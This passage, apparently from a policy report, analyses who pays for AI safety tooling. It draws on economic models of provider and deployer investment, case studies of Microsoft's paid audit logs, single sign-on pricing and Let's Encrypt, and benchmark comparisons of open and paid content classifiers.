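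Because companies' reports overlap, the tenth company raises the total by less than three percentage points. But a bank can't report attacks that only a pharmacy has seen, so Varian's prediction that one contributor does all the work is unrealistic here. Companies have already collected much of the data for their own use, so the main obstacles to sharing it are that a report may embarrass the company, expose customers' details or help a rival.

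Aviation shows that these obstacles can be overcome. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites industry-wide programmes, such as the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, that make reporting easy, protect privacy and have been highly effective at improving safety. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a similar centre for AI security, with anonymised reports, different levels of access and possibly membership fees.

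Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that exchange information may attract antitrust scrutiny. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests an exemption for AI risks modeled on the one in the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information to prevent, investigate or mitigate cyber threats.

A centre that shares incident reports can discourage free riding by giving detailed reports only to companies that contribute their own. But this would exclude small deployers that have little to report, and they may need the warnings most. A possible compromise is to require companies to report serious incidents, while the centre publishes basic warnings for free and reserves the details for contributors. The monitoring software could still be sold.

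An administrators' audit log creates less of a free-rider problem, because it mainly benefits the company that keeps it.

### One provider and ten competing deployers

The pharmacy shares both risks and a provider with other deployers, and often competes with them for customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models one provider that sells access to an AI model to *m* competing deployers. The paper is mainly about extra safety training for the model, not the software around it. Its argument applies reasonably well to classifiers, which also improve with more examples, but less well to monitoring and hardly at all to audit logs.

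The provider first chooses how much safety work to do, then negotiates a fee with each deployer separately. The deployers then choose how much safety work to add and, finally, how much to sell. Accidents hurt deployers through fines and lost reputation, but they don't directly hurt the provider. The provider still has a reason to make the model safer, because deployers will pay more for a model that saves them money.

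| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Number of competing deployers | 10 |
| *n* | Provider's safety level, including a baseline of 1 | The provider chooses |
| *k* | Safety work that each deployer adds | The deployer chooses |
| *ρ* | Transferability: how well the provider's work carries over to deployers' uses | 0.5 |
| *φ* | Provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
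| *λ*ₚ, *λ* | Cost of one unit of safety work to the provider and to a deployer | Equal |
| *k*ₘ | Total safety level that each deployer wants | 12 |

A deployer's total safety level is *k* + *n*^*ρ*, where *k* is the deployer's own level and *n* is the provider's. With *ρ* at 0.5, the provider contributes the square root of *n*, so a provider level of 25 adds 5 units to each deployer's total. The provider's work is less relevant to each deployer than the deployer's own, but all ten deployers benefit from it at once.

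The deployer's cost for each unit it sells is *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*. Here *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the accident cost that safety work can reduce, and *β* measures how quickly it falls. If *A* is the amount by which a deployer's profit drops when this cost rises by one, the deployer wants a total safety level of

*k*ₘ = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

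It adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied, so *k* = *k*ₘ − *n*^*ρ*, or nothing if the provider has already reached *k*ₘ.

Now consider how much the provider will do. If it raises *n* by one small unit, its contribution to each deployer rises by *ρn*^(*ρ*−1). This saves each of the *m* deployers *λ* times that amount, and the provider gets a share *φ* of the saving through higher fees. It stops when its income from one more unit equals the cost:

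*mφλρn*^(*ρ*−1) = *λ*ₚ

With the numbers in the table, this becomes 2.5/√*n* = 1, so *n* is 6.25. If the provider received the whole saving instead of half, the equation would be 5/√*n* = 1 and *n* would be 25, the level that would maximise the joint profit of all eleven companies. Both figures include the baseline of 1 and apply only if the deployers still do some safety work, which requires *k*ₘ to be above 5. The model has a second limit on the provider's investment, but it has no effect in this range.

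These figures also assume that each deployer pays a subscription fee, which covers the running costs of its use plus a fixed sum. If the provider instead adds its profit to the price of each token (the unit of text that AI models process), deployers use the model less and there is less profit to share. When deployers' products are moderately similar, the provider's level would fall from 6.25 to about 4.1.

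### The gap wastes money before it reduces safety

In the example, when a provider chooses 6.25 instead of 25, the deployers make up the difference, so its customers are not much less safe.

| | Provider chooses for itself | Provider works at the joint optimum | Deployers use an open model with only baseline safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's level *n* | 6.25 | 25 | 1 |
| Its contribution to each deployer | 2.5 | 5 | 1 |
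| Added by each deployer | 9.5 | 7 | 11 |
| Total safety for each deployer | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total spending beyond the baseline | 100.25 | 94 | 110 |

Total safety is 12 in every column, but spending differs. At the joint optimum, the provider would spend 18.75 units more and the deployers would spend 25 less, a net saving of 6.25. They miss out on this saving because ten companies each do work that the provider could have done once.

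The deployers can't easily solve this by paying the provider to do more, because each negotiates alone. If the pharmacy paid for better safety work, nine rivals would benefit too. In the last column, the deployers use a free open-weights model, but nobody does shared safety work beyond the baseline because nobody pays for it, so the deployers duplicate even more work.

The level of safety that maximises the industry's joint profit is also a poor guide to how much safety the public needs. Tsoy finds that competition leads deployers to invest more in safety than that level. A safer chatbot lowers a deployer's costs and helps it take customers from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing when customers change supplier. With moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and *β* equal to 1, companies that coordinated everything to maximise their joint profit would choose a total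 safety level of 6, compared with 12 under competition. An agreement between rivals to share safety work should therefore not cover how much safety each offers.

Provider underinvestment does reduce safety when deployers don't make up the difference. Suppose accidents cost deployers much less, so that they want total safety of only 2. The provider would then contribute about 2.2 and the deployers would add nothing. Market welfare, which Tsoy measures as companies' profits plus customers' benefit from what they buy, would be highest with total safety of about 2.7.

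Small deployers face the same problem even if large ones invest heavily. In an extension of the model with unequal firms, each deployer tops up the provider's work only to the level it wants for itself. A small pharmacy with no safety staff may add nothing. It would then get 2.5 units of safety if the provider invests 6.25 and 5 units if the provider invests 25, so its safety depends on the provider's decision. The model's reassuring result depends on deployers having the money and skill to do the missing work.

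### When a legal minimum raises safety

A legal minimum can apply to the deployer's finished system or to the provider's model. In Tsoy's model, a minimum for deployers raises safety only if it is above the level the market already delivers. In the main example, each deployer's total safety level is already 12, so a minimum of 10 would change nothing. A minimum of 15 would make each deployer add 3 more units, bringing total safety to 15, while the provider would stay at 6.25.

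If the law instead set a minimum level of 25 for the provider, the provider would contribute 5 units to each deployer, and the deployers would cut their own work to 7. Total safety would stay at 12, but the duplicated spending would disappear. To raise the total above 12, the law would have to require a provider level above 144, because the square root of 144 is 12. Even a much lower minimum would help the small pharmacy that adds nothing of its own. If either minimum is too strict, though, deployers may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

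The state could also pay part of the provider's costs. In this example, a subsidy of half would raise the provider's level from 6.25 to 25, because it would make up for the half of the savings that the provider doesn't receive. Tsoy finds that making the provider share the deployers' existing liability would leave safety unchanged, because the provider would charge them higher fees. New liability would increase safety work if the accidents were mostly preventable, but could reduce it if they weren't, because the liability would also make the business less profitable.

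*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that, in a model with one provider and one deployer sharing a product's revenue, a weak safety rule for deployers alone can make the product less safe. In the paper's simplest example, the two split revenue equally, and without regulation each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. If the law requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49, the provider can stop all its safety work, because the deployer must still meet the requirement and will make a tiny profit even if it does so alone. Total safety then falls to 0.49, the provider's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, and the deployer's falls from about 0.19 to 0.005.

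The fall in safety is small, but the deployer loses almost everything. The same paper shows that minimum safety standards for both companies can avoid this. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each would have liked to promise this level of work even without regulation, but couldn't trust the other to keep its promise.

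The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how a deployer responds to a worse AI model. In Tsoy's model, the deployer wants a certain total amount of safety and makes up any shortfall even when no rule requires it, so a weak minimum gives the provider no new opportunity to cut its work. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated deployer adds a fixed amount to whatever the provider supplies. The provider therefore knows that cutting its own work would make the product less safe and reduce its revenue. If the deployer has to meet a minimum, the provider can cut its work without expecting those losses.

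Which model is more realistic probably depends on the deployer. A bank with its own safety team may know how much total safety it wants, while a small pharmacy may install one standard filter regardless of the AI model's quality. A legislator who can't tell which kind of deployer is more common would be safer setting duties for both the provider and the deployer. Both models are theoretical, and the example figures are not estimates for real companies.

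### Harm to consumers and catastrophic risks

Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts companies' profits and the benefit customers get from what they buy, but not the direct harm to consumers from accidents. If the pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the measure includes the pharmacy's fines and lost sales, but not the customer's injury. The finding that competition can lead to too much safety work therefore leaves out the direct harm to consumers that this work could prevent.

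An appendix also considers harm to consumers. The best level of safety work usually rises if that work can prevent most of the harm. But it can fall if each sale carries a risk that safety work can't remove, because safer systems are cheaper to run, so companies sell more of them and more consumers are injured. The appendix doesn't cover harm to anyone else, such as people shown in faked images.

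The model also assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly and that access to AI doesn't let one deployer drive the others out of business. It covers ordinary errors, such as unqualified advice, that become less frequent as developers add training examples. It explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers that share the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so the less cautious firm can endanger both. This resembles Varian's weakest-effort case, except that the firms can watch each other and respond.

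If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, both slow down out of self-interest alone, because neither wants to lose its future profits. Between these levels, either outcome can persist, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but doesn't always rule out a race.

Restraint also becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because one firm can build a larger lead before the other reacts. This is an argument for requiring developers to disclose what their unreleased systems can do. Better filters for customers' messages or cheaper audit logs would not provide that information. Because the firms in this model care only about their own lost profits, they might accept a risk of disaster that is far too high for everyone else who would suffer from it.

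## What happened when security features were sold separately

Economic models can predict who would pay for a safety tool, but not how many people go unprotected when a seller charges for one. Three cases from ordinary software provide some evidence. Microsoft used to charge extra for detailed security logs, many software companies still charge extra for single sign-on, and website owners once had to buy most of the certificates needed for encryption.

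### The log that the State Department had paid for

In May 2023, hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese government began reading email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that a user had logged in. The key let them forge that confirmation, and a flaw in Microsoft's checks made the forgeries work on company and government accounts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an inquiry by US officials and private experts, the hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

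The State Department was the first victim to notice. On 15 June its security staff saw something odd in the mail systems, and the next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts. The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records each time a person or program opens items in a mailbox. The staff had worked out which programs normally opened these items, and the rule flagged anything that didn't fit that pattern. It had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft, which then found the other 21 organisations.

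Microsoft supplied this log only with its premium audit product, which the State Department had bought through a higher-level government licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had it. Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the intrusion on 23 June and switched on the premium log, but couldn't provide entries for the preceding weeks because it had never collected them. Microsoft initially dated the theft from Commerce to 21 June, but other logs it supplied later showed that the hackers had first got in on 6 June. British victims also lacked the premium log, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre couldn't verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

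CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, imitated the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the log. If Microsoft had collected that log for every victim, it would therefore have had evidence of each attack.

The Cyber Safety Review Board blames the intrusion on a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. The missing log did not let the hackers in, but the other victims would have had to pay Microsoft extra for it. Without it, they had little chance of noticing the intrusion themselves, and they later struggled to find out what the hackers had read.

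The State Department's licence also protected 21 organisations that had not paid for it. If each victim that watched such a log had an independent 10% chance of noticing the hackers, the chance that at least one would notice would be 19% with two victims watching and 90% with all 22. This benefit to others is an externality, so too few customers will buy the log.

But buying the log would not have been enough. The Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail because it contains so many entries, and that smaller organisations would find the analysis difficult. The State Department's staff based their alerts on three years of experience with suspicious access to mailboxes. If the pharmacy had bought the premium plan but had nobody to read the log, it would probably have noticed nothing in June. In July, however, it could have searched the log to find out which mailboxes the hackers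 had opened.

How long a customer can keep the log also matters. Microsoft advised customers to check their records as far back as April 2021. Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that analyses the company's products, pointed out that standard customers could see back only to June 2023. Premium customers could see back to September 2022, or further if they had already arranged to keep their logs for longer.

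### How the log became free

CISA had objected to such charges before the intrusion. Nextgov's *CISA Director* (November 2022) reported that the agency's head, Jen Easterly, had again urged Microsoft and similar companies not to sell basic security as an optional extra. CISA staff had identified several logs that were critical for detecting attacks but cost extra under Microsoft's basic enterprise licence, and the agency spent about a year working with the company to change this. In *When Tech Vendors Make Important Logging Info Available for Free, Everyone Wins*, CISA's Goldstein wrote that making organisations pay more for necessary logs is "a recipe for inadequate visibility".

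Microsoft agreed in July 2023, about a week after it disclosed the intrusion. Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* announced that standard customers would get detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. Microsoft would also keep their logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. Premium customers still got longer storage (one year by default and up to ten years with a further licence), tools for working out how far an intrusion had spread, and automated ways of moving logs into other software.

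Microsoft planned to begin the change in September 2023. In early 2024, after a six-month pilot, CISA announced that all civilian federal agencies using Microsoft's audit product would get the expanded logs whatever their licence, and that Microsoft would switch them on automatically. CISA's general principle is that technology companies should provide good audit logs "at no extra charge or additional configuration". Removing the configuration step matters because customers won't switch on a free log they don't know about. CISA later published a playbook explaining how to use the new logs, which suggests that using them still took skill even after they became free.

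The Cyber Safety Review Board went further than Microsoft had. It wrote that selling detailed security logs as part of a paid package "should stop." It wants cloud companies to log all access to customers' business data, including access by the companies' own staff, and to keep the logs for at least six months without charging extra. But it accepts that many customers will still need additional tools to analyse the logs, so it does not object to companies charging for those tools.

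The case is strong evidence that charging for logs left victims without records, but much weaker evidence that free logs lead customers to detect more attacks. Microsoft and CISA reported the numbers of log types and licences in their announcements, not the number of intrusions found. The US government, a major customer and a victim, had pressed for the change before an embarrassing failure made the issue public, so the change was not simply a response to ordinary customers' demands. A pharmacy that wants a free log from its AI supplier has no comparable influence.

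### Why small firms go without single sign-on

Single sign-on (SSO) spares employees a separate password for each service and lets a company cut off a departing employee's access in one place. Without it, a pharmacy might close a former employee's email account but forget the one that controls its chatbot.

CISA's *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024) examined why many small firms don't use SSO and often track passwords and accounts in spreadsheets instead. CISA reviewed earlier research and held focus groups and individual discussions with SSO vendors, network auditors, companies that manage technology for others, nonprofits and small firms. It recruited participants through existing contacts, market research and referrals, and continued until further discussions added nothing new.

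CISA doesn't say how many people took part, and it warns that the results can't be generalised to all small firms. The participating firms had adopted SSO or were considering it, so the study probably missed those that had never thought about it. The study is useful for identifying obstacles, but it can't show how many firms each obstacle stops.

Price was a major complaint. Software companies often include SSO only in a premium plan that costs more per user, requires a minimum number of users and contains features small firms don't want. Suppose the pharmacy has six employees and pays $10 a month for each. If the plan with SSO costs $25 per user and has a minimum of 25 users, the monthly bill would rise from $60 to $625. That is more than ten times as much, although the advertised price per user is only two and a half times as high.

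Real price differences can be larger. *Explaining the backlash to the SSO tax* (Moore, 2024) gives the example of HubSpot, a marketing and sales platform whose starter plan cost $15 a month, while the plan with SSO cost $1,500 and included many other features. Moore also cites a poll of more than 100 security chiefs by the security company Grip. It found that 80% of the online applications employees used were outside their companies' SSO systems, and that licensing cost was the main reason. Both sources have commercial interests, since Moore wrote for 1Password, which sells a password manager for applications without SSO, and Grip sells security for online applications.

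The small firms in CISA's study also described obstacles that a price cut wouldn't remove:

- They lacked people with the time and skill to set up SSO.
- Vendors' instructions were incomplete, vague and often inaccurate. Even experienced users had to contact customer support repeatedly.
- Some of their older software couldn't work with SSO without an expensive upgrade.
- They gave SSO a low priority, often until a security incident changed their minds.

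Vendors had a different impression. They thought that their training materials were good enough and that the benefits of SSO justified its price.

CISA recommends that vendors separate SSO from premium bundles, relax their user minimums and improve their instructions. It also suggests letting companies that manage technology for small firms pool licences. If four firms with six employees each shared the 25-user minimum in the example above, each would pay about $156 a month instead of $625. CISA had already argued in 2023, in joint guidance with the National Security Agency, that every plan aimed at businesses should include SSO.

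### The vendors' defence

Vendors say that SSO costs them money to support. *The SSO Tax is Smart Business, and Bad Security*, an essay critical of the charge, acknowledges that SSO can be hard to configure and that customers often lock themselves out of their accounts. Moore quotes an engineering manager at Sketch, a design software company, who found it easy to support sign-in through Google or Microsoft but very time-consuming to support the unusual systems that some large companies build for themselves.

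But Moore also quotes Ben Orenstein, whose company Tuple stopped charging extra for SSO. Orenstein says that SSO costs "close to nothing" after a little automation, so the extra charge is all profit. Both accounts could be true if Orenstein is describing common connections and the Sketch manager unusual ones. Support costs may therefore justify a charge for custom connections, but they don't explain well why a six-person firm should pay ten times as much to sign in through Google.

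The other defence is that SSO identifies customers who can afford to pay more. O'Leary, in *An unpopular perspective on the SSO tax*, writes that customers on the most expensive plans are "paying for being the kind of customer that needs SSO". O'Leary co-founded SSOReady, which helps software companies offer SSO. He argues that if vendors couldn't use SSO to separate their customers, they might drop their cheap plans or remove more important features from them. *Site of Shame (2020)* adds that no single feature separates customers perfectly, so vendors bundle several together.

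*Withholding Single Sign-On from SaaS Customers is Bad for Business and Security* objects that the need for SSO is a poor measure of what customers gain from a product or can afford. Letting employees log in through a central system doesn't make an accounting program any better at accounting. A clinic with 20 employees may need SSO to protect medical records but have little money. O'Leary admits that some customers need SSO but are sensitive to price, though he thinks the alternatives are worse.

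According to *The SSO Tax is Smart Business, and Bad Security*, the workplace messaging service Slack compromises by including sign-in through Google in its cheapest paid plan and reserving the connections that large companies tend to need for more expensive plans. Langfuse similarly gives away ordinary single sign-on (SSO) but charges for automated user provisioning. The essay recommends this approach but opposes a ban on charging for security features, because companies develop many of them to sell. A ban could make existing features cheaper but discourage companies from developing new ones.

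### How most web traffic came to be encrypted

When a customer types a question into a pharmacy's website, encryption stops the operator of a café's wifi network from reading it. For browsers to trust that encryption, the site needs a certificate that links its name to an encryption key. A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site.

Before 2015, most site owners bought certificates, often for ten to several hundred dollars a year. They also had to create a key, prove that they controlled the site, install the certificate and remember to renew it. In December 2015, a nonprofit certificate authority called Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public. A program on the site's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt tells it to put a particular file at a particular address. If Let's Encrypt finds the file there, it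 issues a certificate valid for 90 days, which the program can install and renew without human help.

About 39% of page loads in Firefox were encrypted when Let's Encrypt opened. The share rose to close to half in January 2017, about 77% at the end of 2018 and 81% in early 2020. Let's Encrypt was not the only cause of the increase, and there was no comparable web without it to measure its effect against.

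Free certificates alone had not been enough to get most web traffic encrypted. The company StartCom had offered them for personal websites for years before Let's Encrypt, but owners had to obtain and install them by hand. StartCom also charged about $25 to cancel a certificate. This became a problem in 2014, when a flaw called Heartbleed exposed websites' secret keys and owners with free certificates had to pay to cancel them.

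Suppose that each year a certificate costs $50 and takes three hours of work at $60 an hour, for a total of $230. Making the certificate free would save $50, while automating the work would save almost $180. A hosting company with 100,000 customer sites would need 300,000 hours a year to do the work manually, or roughly 150 full-time employees. With automation, the company can encrypt every site by default, including those whose owners have never heard of certificates.

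In a laboratory experiment published in 2019, Christian Tiefenau and colleagues had 31 participants set up encryption both in the traditional way and with Let's Encrypt and its companion program, Certbot. The automated method was easier to use and produced more secure configurations.

Browser warnings gave site owners another reason to adopt encryption. In January 2017, Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card details, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. The share of page loads that were encrypted rose by about ten percentage points in the year before the first warnings and by nearly 30 in the two years after. The warnings may have sped up the change, but Let's Encrypt was also growing quickly in those years, so it's unclear from these figures how much each contributed.

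Large websites account for many page loads, but they could afford to buy certificates and had other reasons to encrypt their traffic, including Google's decision in 2014 to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in search results. Free certificates probably had the greatest effect among small sites, which hardly affect the share of page loads that are encrypted. The warnings and the free certificates also depended on each other. Browser makers would have found it much harder to label millions of hobbyists' sites "Not secure" if the owners had needed to buy a certificate to remove the label.

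### When price was the obstacle

| | Microsoft's logs | Single sign-on | Website certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of supplying it | Storage, which grows with use | Low for common connections, higher for unusual ones | About two cents per site per year |
| Main obstacle besides price | People able to read the logs | Setup, poor instructions and old software | Manual installation and renewal |
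| What widened access | Government pressure and a public failure | Some vendors' decisions to include it in cheaper plans | Free automated certificates, then browser warnings |

The certificate figure comes from early 2020, when Let's Encrypt served about 192 million websites on a yearly budget of roughly $3.35 million.

Price matters most when the supplier can provide the protection without any work by the customer. Microsoft could have recorded access to the Commerce Department's mailboxes before anyone there knew of a threat, so the licence was the main obstacle. With SSO, the customer has to change how its employees log in, so removing the charge solves only part of the problem. Certificates required similar effort until automation let hosting companies do the work for their customers.

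Free logs help customers notice an attack as it happens and investigate it afterwards. To notice it, a customer needs skilled staff already in place to watch the log or write a rule like "Big Yellow Taxi". A small firm without such staff can still investigate by hiring an expert for a few days, provided that the log already exists.

### What carries over to AI tools

The Microsoft case applies most directly to audit logs of administrators' actions, which LiteLLM and Langfuse reserve for paying customers. These logs are small, the supplier can switch them on by default, and nobody can recreate missing entries after an incident. These are strong reasons to include a basic version in every plan, even if the pharmacy rarely looks at it.

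Conversation records are bulkier and more sensitive than Microsoft's log, which recorded who had opened an email but not its contents. The closest AI equivalent is a log of who has opened stored conversations, which would be much less intrusive than another copy of the conversations. However, it wouldn't help a patient prove what the chatbot had told her.

The length of storage matters for both. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, so a log that disappeared after 30 days could have lost the beginning of the attack. OpenAI's conversation logs for ChatGPT workspaces disappear after 30 days unless the customer downloads them. But keeping everything is expensive. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) withdrew an earlier US government order partly because storing vast quantities of logs had not been cost-effective for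 most agencies. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes a cheaper approach, in which organisations keep recent logs ready to search and move older ones to slower storage. If an AI supplier offers recent logs free and charges for long-term storage, the Board's six months would be a sensible length for the free part.

Monitoring, like SSO, depends more on skill. A free monitoring program would not have given the pharmacy the State Department's three years of experience. But experts can share some of what they know. During the intrusion, CISA told other agencies which unusual entries to look for, and any agency with the premium log could search for them. AI suppliers could publish rules for detecting stolen access keys, which look much the same at a pharmacy and a bank. Rules for spotting dangerous questions about medicines would still need somebody who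 understands the pharmacy's work.

Unlike certificates, content classifiers use computing power on every message. If screening costs a hundredth of a cent per message, a deployer with one million messages a month will spend $1,200 a year, about 60,000 times what Let's Encrypt spent per website. A nonprofit could hardly afford to run a classifier for every deployer, though it could publish one for them to run themselves.

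Browser warnings have no obvious equivalent for classifiers either. A browser can check a certificate in a fraction of a second and tell the visitor if it is invalid, but a chatbot's user can't see whether the deployer has installed a filter, let alone how many dangerous answers it misses. Certificates offer a more useful lesson in how a company running the infrastructure can protect customers who would never have set up the protection themselves. AI providers can do this by screening messages by default, though a filter, unlike a certificate, will sometimes block a patient's legitimate question.

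## Whether open classifiers match closed ones

A free classifier is a poor choice if it misses more dangerous messages than a paid one or raises so many false alarms that staff stop reading them. Open classifiers have improved quickly, and in one 2026 test an open model scored slightly higher than two paid general-purpose models. But the 2026 tests described here don't compare open classifiers with the moderation services that large companies offer to deployers, which is the comparison buyers most need.

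### Why the false-positive rate matters

To test a classifier, researchers give it messages that people or other AI models have already labelled harmful or safe. They measure the share of harmful messages it flags (its catch rate) and the share of safe messages it flags (its false-positive rate). Lowering the score at which a classifier flags a message raises both rates, so comparing two classifiers' catch rates is fair only if their false-positive rates are equal.

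Because harmful conversations are rare, even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a deployer screens a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, with a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and has a 5% false-positive rate. It will flag 900 harmful conversations and 49,950 safe ones, so a reviewer must open about 57 flagged conversations to find one that is harmful. With a 1% false-positive rate and the same catch rate, the reviewer would open about 12.

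The F1 score can hide this problem. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and safe messages, the same classifier at the 5% rate has an F1 score of 92%. On the million conversations, its score is 3.5%. Test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful messages than ordinary traffic, so a deployer learns more from the catch rate at a false-positive rate it can accept.

### Iris Content Guard and seven open rivals

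In November 2026 the AI company Reflection released the weights of a classifier that gives each message 14 scores, one for each kind of harm, and generates no text. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) explain in *Iris Content Guard* that they built it from one of Reflection's own language models. That model separated harmful from safe messages better at its 18th layer than at its 32nd and last, so they removed the final 14 layers, which also saved computing power.

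Iris was compared with seven other open models on 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses, all in English. Each model had its own threshold, chosen to flag at most 5% of the safe items.

| Model | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught | Computing power per item (Iris = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 78.6% | 93.2% | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 66.1% | 35.4% | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 62.3% | 31.0% | 3.2 |
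| Shieldstral | 40.4% | 65.7% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 45.2% | 65.6% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.1% | 39.5% | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.6% | 31.0% | 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.2% | 48.3% | 10.0 |

The last three are general-purpose models that the researchers used as classifiers. DeepSeek's F1 score on requests was 88.5%, close to Iris's 88.8%, but it caught far fewer harmful requests under the 5% limit. Models that reason before they answer tend to give every verdict a confidence score near the maximum, whether or not it is correct, so raising the threshold discards many correct flags along with the false ones.

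Iris's large lead on requests also depends on how many safe requests each model may flag. At a limit of 10%, Iris catches 88.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek 87.3%. On responses, Iris still has a clear lead at that limit, catching 97.5% of harmful ones against 87.0% for the best rival.

Reflection wrote the policy, trained Iris on it and built the test around it. Six of the rivals received the policy only in their instructions, and Qwen3Guard used its own. Public benchmarks reduce Iris's advantage. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, Shieldstral's F1 score averaged 81.9% and Iris's 81.6%. When the researchers removed the roughly 16% of items whose labels both DeepSeek and GLM judged to conflict with Iris's policy, Iris's average rose to 94% and Shieldstral's to 87%. Testing a classifier on the policy it is meant to enforce is reasonable, but a deployer with a different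 policy should expect Iris to perform worse than Reflection's figures suggest.

### Whether reasoning helps

Several open classifiers write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether this makes them more accurate by training the same models on the same 127,465 examples, with and without the reasoning. One small language model had an F1 score of 81.4% either way, and another scored 73% with reasoning and 80% without. When a reasoning classifier wrote its reasoning again, the verdict changed for only about 5% of messages, which suggests that the verdict was mostly fixed before the reasoning began.

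Na also released LeanGuard, an open classifier that doesn't reason and has less than a seventieth as many parameters as Iris. Its average F1 score was 82.9%, slightly higher than that of a reasoning classifier that needs about 100 times as much computing power. At a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful content, while the reasoning classifier caught 10.1%. In the million conversations, each would raise about 10,000 false alarms, but LeanGuard would find 448 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and the reasoning classifier would find 101.

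This result helps small deployers because a model of LeanGuard's size needs only modest hardware. But LeanGuard can't read the pharmacy's rule about doses, and Na tested only fairly small models on short, simple decisions. Reasoning may still help with policies that have several conditions and exceptions.

### Open models and paid ones

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested open models and two paid general-purpose models from OpenAI on the same set of about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks. Roughly half the items were harmful.

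| Model | F1 score | Safe items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (open) | 86.3% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| gpt-5.4-mini (paid) | 85.3% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (paid) | 84.3% | 5.7% | 24.9% |

The open model has the highest F1 score, but it might not be the best choice for a deployer. In the million conversations, Qwen would find 107 more harmful ones than gpt-5.4-mini but raise about 89,000 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing a harmful conversation is at least about 830 times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be true for suicide risk but hardly for rude language. Hu also left Qwen2.5-32B out of the main ranking because it ran only once and its numerical precision varied between benchmarks.

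Other open models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the safe items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Accuracy differs far more among open models than between the best of them and the two paid models, so a deployer can infer little about a model's accuracy from the fact that it is open.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an older test, does include commercial moderation services. It tested 19 filters against more than 150 real policies in eight fields, such as finance and education. Several open filters had much higher F1 scores than the services from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft.

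| Filter | Private messaging | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (open, from IBM) | 71.1% | 90.4% | 85.0% |
| WildGuard (open) | 76.0% | 86.5% | 80.2% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 39.1% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 22.0% | 16.6% | 59.1% |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | 20.2% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

These figures shouldn't guide a purchase in late 2026, because all the suppliers have had more than a year to change their products. The test also rewarded filters whose categories happened to match its rules. Microsoft designed its service mainly to detect hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so its score of zero on insider trading and money laundering reflects what the service covers more than how well it works. The low scores on private messaging are harder to explain this way. Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, which sells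 AI security tools, although their test doesn't include its products.

### How far benchmarks can settle the matter

Ovalle and colleagues found that many models score above 95% on several public benchmarks, which leaves little room to tell good classifiers from better ones. Na draws a similar conclusion from the success of such a small model. The scores also depend on who decides what is harmful, since Iris gained more than 12 points on the public requests when its makers removed the disputed labels. The AI-generated labels in their training data matched human judgments on 88% of the requests and 83% of the responses they checked. With labels this uncertain, a difference of one or two points between classifiers means very little.

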